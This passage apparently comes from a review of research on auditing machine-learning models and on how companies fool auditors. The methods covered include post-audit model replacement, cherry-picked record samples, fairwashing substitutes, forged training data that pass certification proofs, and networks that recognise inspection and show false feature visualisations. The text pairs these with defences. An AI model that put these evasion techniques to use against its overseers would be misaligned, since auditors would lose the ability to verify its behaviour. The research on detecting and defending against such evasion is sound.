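A company can also answer every query truthfully and replace the model later. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, ask how much damage this can do if the new model has to repeat the old decisions for everyone in the audit but can treat all others as it likes. They prove that the company can always increase the gap by at least

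(N − B) / s_max

where B is the number of people the auditor checks and s_max is the size of the larger group. N counts the people whose decisions the company would reverse to widen the gap, namely those refused in the favoured group and those approved in the other.

In the fairwashing example, N is 200 refused men plus 200 approved women. If the auditor checks 100 people, the bound is (400 − 100)/500 = 0.60, so the gap can grow from 0.20 to at least 0.80. The bound is this low only if everyone checked is a refused man or an approved woman. An auditor who also wants equal numbers of men and women in the sample, and an estimate of the present gap to within 0.05, has to use some of the checks on other people, and the gap can then grow by at least 0.675.

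When Verma and colleagues call the first bound tight for equally large groups, they overlook that a company could switch which group it favors. If the auditor has checked only refused men and approved women, the new model can refuse every man and approve every woman without contradicting the audit. The gap is then 1, because the paper defines it as an absolute value. The auditor does best by guarding equally against a model that favors men and one that favors women, but this still allows a gap of 0.90. A random sample of 100 people allows about 0.92, so choosing carefully hardly helps. This agrees with an earlier result by Godinot and others, which Verma and colleagues cite, that no way of choosing queries beats random sampling if the model is flexible enough.

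Real models are less flexible than the theorem assumes. In experiments with logistic regression and small neural networks, the gap always grew by less than the theoretical bounds. With logistic regression on the COMPAS reoffending data, it grew very little once the auditor had checked more than about 50 people. An auditor who can verify the type of model therefore learns more from the same number of queries. The bounds also apply to a single audit, and repeated unannounced checks would give the company less time to use the new model.

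### Records that the company selects

Sometimes the company hands over a sample of past decisions instead of answering queries. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) studies a company that picks the sample to make itself look fair. The auditor compares two groups by dividing the lower approval rate by the higher one, and requires a ratio of at least 0.8, a common threshold in discrimination rules. A supervisory authority can later demand the full data and check whether the sample was representative.

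Among the distributions that reach the threshold, the company looks for the one closest to its real data and draws the sample from it. If the company measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, the solution gives each real record a weight. Records with the same group and decision get the same weight, so approved women appear a little more often and approved men a little less.

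A lender can more easily pass off a manipulated sample as random when the sample is small. Suppose a lender with many customers approves 60% of men and 40% of women, a ratio of 0.67. A random sample of 50 men and 50 women would include about 30 approved men and 20 approved women. The lender instead submits a sample with 28 and 23, which raises the ratio to 0.82. Chance alone produces a deviation at least this large more than half the time, so no sensible test would reject the sample. With 500 men and 500 women, the lender would need about 281 approved men and 225 approved women to reach a ratio of 0.80, instead of the expected 300 and 200. Chance produces a deviation at least that large less than 2% of the time, so a test at the 95% confidence level would reject the sample.

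Lafargue and colleagues compare several such tests, all of which require the full data. An authority with this data can also calculate the true ratio, so the tests are most useful for showing that the company selected its sample deceptively, which the authority could treat as a separate offence.

### Explanations on request

In the fairwashing example, the substitute rule list agreed with the unfair model for 90% of men and 90% of women but showed no gap between them. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) presents a test called FRAUD-Detect that would expose this list. The test compares the list's errors for men and women, separately for people the model approved and people it refused. The table compares the dishonest list with an honest substitute that errs equally often for everyone.

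| | Honest, men | Honest, women | Dishonest, men | Dishonest, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the model overall | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Approves people the model approved | 90% | 90% | 83% | 100% |
| Approves people the model refused | 10% | 10% | 0% | 17% |
| Approval rate | 58% | 42% | 50% | 50% |

The dishonest list has to err against men and in favour of women to remove the gap, as the middle rows show. FRAUD-Detect measures the difference between the groups' error rates as a KL divergence and raises an alarm if it exceeds a chosen threshold. It needs the substitute's answers and the real decisions for the people who have complained. The company can't change those decisions because people received them before the audit.

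The honest substitute also understates the discrimination, with a gap of 16 points instead of 20. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues prove that this always happens when an imperfect substitute has the same error rates in both groups:

model's gap − substitute's gap = model's gap × (1 + F − T)

Here T is the rate in the second row of the table and F the rate in the third, so the shortfall is 0.20 × (1 + 0.1 − 0.9) = 0.04. They conclude that fairwashing is impossible to eliminate while the model is unfair. But the shortfall vanishes as the substitute approaches a perfect copy, and a substitute with different error rates in the two groups could match the model's gap exactly. Still, the formula shows that an auditor can't infer deceit merely because the substitute's gap is smaller than the model's.

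The researchers also tested FRAUD-Detect against a company that knows about it and looks for the fairest substitute that would pass. For one model trained on the COMPAS data, the real gap was 0.214. The company could present a substitute with no gap when the threshold was 0.2, but the smallest gap it could present at a threshold of 0.1 was 0.107. The researchers describe the test as robust to such a company, although the company could hide half of the discrimination even at the stricter setting. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues explain that this is possible because the company knows its own model's decisions and can therefore work out what the auditor will accept.

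The auditor may also lack the data for this test, because most people who complain have been refused. If all of them have been refused, the auditor can calculate only the third row of the table.

*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji et al., 2021) found two more obstacles. A dishonest substitute built for one group of complainants also worked for other people, so a company could keep using it to justify later decisions. It also transferred to other models, which means a company can fairwash a model without using that model's predictions. The paper suggests calculating the range of gaps among substitutes that imitate a model well. If the range is wide, a single substitute with a small gap is weak evidence.

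### The model's weights

An auditor with a copy of the weights can run the model in private, so the company can't see the queries and prepare special answers. The auditor can run as many queries as time allows. The auditor also chooses the explanation method, the reference data and the random seeds, so the company loses most of the freedom that Bordt et al. and Hinns et al. described.

This doesn't help if the company trained the model to produce false maps. An auditor who correctly computed the gradient of the bank's manipulated loan model would still get a map showing that gender hardly matters. To undo the manipulation, the auditor also needs realistic data, for instance to project the map onto the data manifold. A backdoor also stays hidden if none of the auditor's inputs contains the trigger.

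The auditor must also know that the copy matches the model in use, which a cryptographic commitment can ensure. The company publishes a string of characters computed from the model's weights. The string reveals nothing about the weights, and no one could feasibly find other weights that match it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes how an insurer could then give every customer a proof that the committed model made the decision. Such a proof also prevents the later model replacement that Verma and colleagues analyse.

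Companies usually refuse to hand over their weights, but they can use a zero-knowledge proof instead. The proof convinces another party that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data.

### Proving that an explanation was computed correctly

Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, apply these tools to LIME. Their protocol works as follows.

1. The company commits to its weights before any customer applies. It also commits to LIME's settings or publishes them.
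2. The customer sends an application and a random number. The company adds a random number of its own, to which it has already committed, and the sum determines which altered copies of the application LIME uses.
3. The company returns the decision, the explanation and a proof that it followed the procedure with the committed weights.
4. The customer's software checks the proof.

The company can't answer with a map from a different, fair-looking model. It also can't try many seeds and keep the most convenient result, because it doesn't know the customer's number in advance.

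Zero-knowledge proofs of long calculations are slow, so Yadav and colleagues avoid repeating LIME's linear fit inside the proof. LIME looks for the scores with the smallest error, and a formula gives a lower limit on the error of any solution to this kind of problem. The proof only has to show that the error of the company's scores is within a small distance of that limit, which takes far less work than finding the scores.

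They also tested BorderLIME, which first looks for a nearby point where the decision changes and explains the model there, so that the altered copies don't all get the same decision. These are the average costs for one explanation:

| | LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Time to create the proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

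A customer could check such a proof easily, and a bank could probably create one for each disputed refusal. But the networks tested had only two layers of 16 neurons and at most 23 input features, and the server had 64 processors and 256 GB of memory. Yadav and colleagues also used only 300 altered copies, compared with LIME's default of 5,000. The proof has to cover the model's prediction for every copy, so a larger network or a more stable explanation would require more computation.

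The proof shows that the company ran LIME correctly on a particular model, but not that the explanation is faithful. A company could commit to a model like those of Slack and colleagues and run LIME on it as the protocol requires. The model would answer most of the altered copies with its harmless classifier, and the customer would receive a valid proof of a misleading explanation. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't prevent this manipulation, and refer to proofs of training as the remedy.

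### The training data and process

An auditor who could watch training would notice if the loss contained a penalty on the explanation, as in the attacks by Heo's and Anders's groups. A zero-knowledge proof of training is meant to give the same assurance without revealing the data. *ZKBoost* (2026) defines such a proof for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. Anyone who can produce a valid proof must know a dataset from which the agreed algorithm produces the model.

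The proof does not show where the dataset came from. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) states openly that a company which forges its dataset falls outside its threat model. Luck and colleagues show what such a company can do when it knows in advance which records the auditor will use. In their example, an insurer wants to refuse most claims and still pass a test of accuracy:

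1. It puts all the auditor's records into its training data with the correct decisions.
2. For each record and each numerical feature, it adds two invented records, one with a slightly higher value and one with a slightly lower value. It labels them all "refuse".
3. It trains a decision tree by the standard algorithm until every branch ends in records with the same label.

Luck and colleagues prove that this tree approves a claim only if every feature is very close to its value in one of the auditor's records. The tree gets all the auditor's records right and refuses nearly everyone else. The insurer can also truthfully prove that it trained the tree correctly. In the researchers' experiments, a model could pass with over 99% accuracy on the audit data but less than 30% on new data of the same kind.

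The forged data are hard to recognise. With 1,000 audit records and ten features, the insurer adds 20,000 invented records, but it can also add more copies of the genuine ones until the averages match. The paper proves that the insurer can always pass Welch's t-test, a standard comparison of averages, in this way. In a variant that defeats fairness tests, the insurer labels the auditor's records at random, so that both groups do equally well, and labels the invented neighbours purely by group.

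Luck and colleagues judged six of nine published certification schemes to be at least partly vulnerable. For three of these, they based this judgment on the schemes' apparent use of public datasets, because the descriptions leave out details of the audit. The cryptography was sound in all of them.

The attack suggests a way to falsify explanations too, although the researchers did not test it. A lender could fill its training data with artificial records like those LIME generates and label them by a harmless rule. Standard training might then produce a model like the ones Slack's group built, with no suspicious term in the loss.

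The remedy is for the company to commit to its model before the auditor draws fresh records that are independent of the model and its training data. Luck and colleagues prove that a model that passes under these conditions also has the property on the wider population, up to a small error. The auditor can't safely reuse records once a company has seen them.

This works for accuracy or the gap in approval rates, which an auditor can calculate from decisions. Certifying that explanations are faithful would also require an agreed measure of faithfulness, and the bank's misleading map got a better score than the true one on the usual deletion test.

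*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) avoids part of this problem by judging explanations by what they predict. The explanations it covers score each training record instead of each input feature. Good scores predict how the model would have behaved if trained on a different selection of the records. A third party can check the scores by retraining the model a number of times that doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, and the check's guarantee holds even if the developer cheats with unlimited computing power. For a large model, however, even a few retrainings require a lot of computing power.

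### Pictures of what a neuron responds to

An auditor who has the weights can also study individual parts of a network. A feature visualisation is a picture that shows what a single unit, such as a neuron, responds to. A program creates the picture by starting with random noise and adjusting the pixels to maximise the unit's output. Some researchers have proposed using these pictures to audit models.

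Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose pictures have nothing to do with how they process photographs. They started from Inception-V1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and combined a unit F that responds to feathers with a unit D that responds to doughnuts. A small extra classifier E outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a feature visualisation. The new unit A computes, in effect,

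A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

where k is a very large number. For a photograph, the first term is zero and A responds to feathers. During visualisation, the second term is zero and the program draws a doughnut. The trick is the same as in the attack on LIME and SHAP, since the model recognises the inspection and behaves differently.

Geirhos and colleagues replaced all the units in the last layer in this way. They could swap the pictures between units or make a unit display the *Mona Lisa*. Classifier E was right 99.49% of the time, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

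A second method needs no classifier. Feature visualisations usually produce much stronger responses than photographs, so the researchers added units that stay at zero until the response exceeds any that photographs produce. In a ResNet-50, they made the visualisations for all 512 units of a layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

The attacker must control the network's structure, which Geirhos and colleagues say may rarely be plausible. An auditor with the weights could search for the additions. The first method adds a classifier with no obvious purpose, and the second adds units that never respond to real photographs. A simpler check is to collect the photographs that activate a unit most. In the manipulated Inception network, the photographs for unit A would still show feathers, because the attack barely changes how the unit responds to photographs. An inspection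 tool that relies on real inputs is therefore harder to manipulate in this way than one that creates its own.

The researchers found a related problem in networks that nobody had manipulated. If the picture for a "cat" unit shows what the network looks for in cats, it should activate much the same units in each layer as photographs of cats do. They compared the activations layer by layer and found that the network processes the pictures and the photographs along largely different paths. They also proved that feature visualisation is guaranteed to be reliable only if the user already knows a great deal about the network, in which case an auditor would have less need of the picture.
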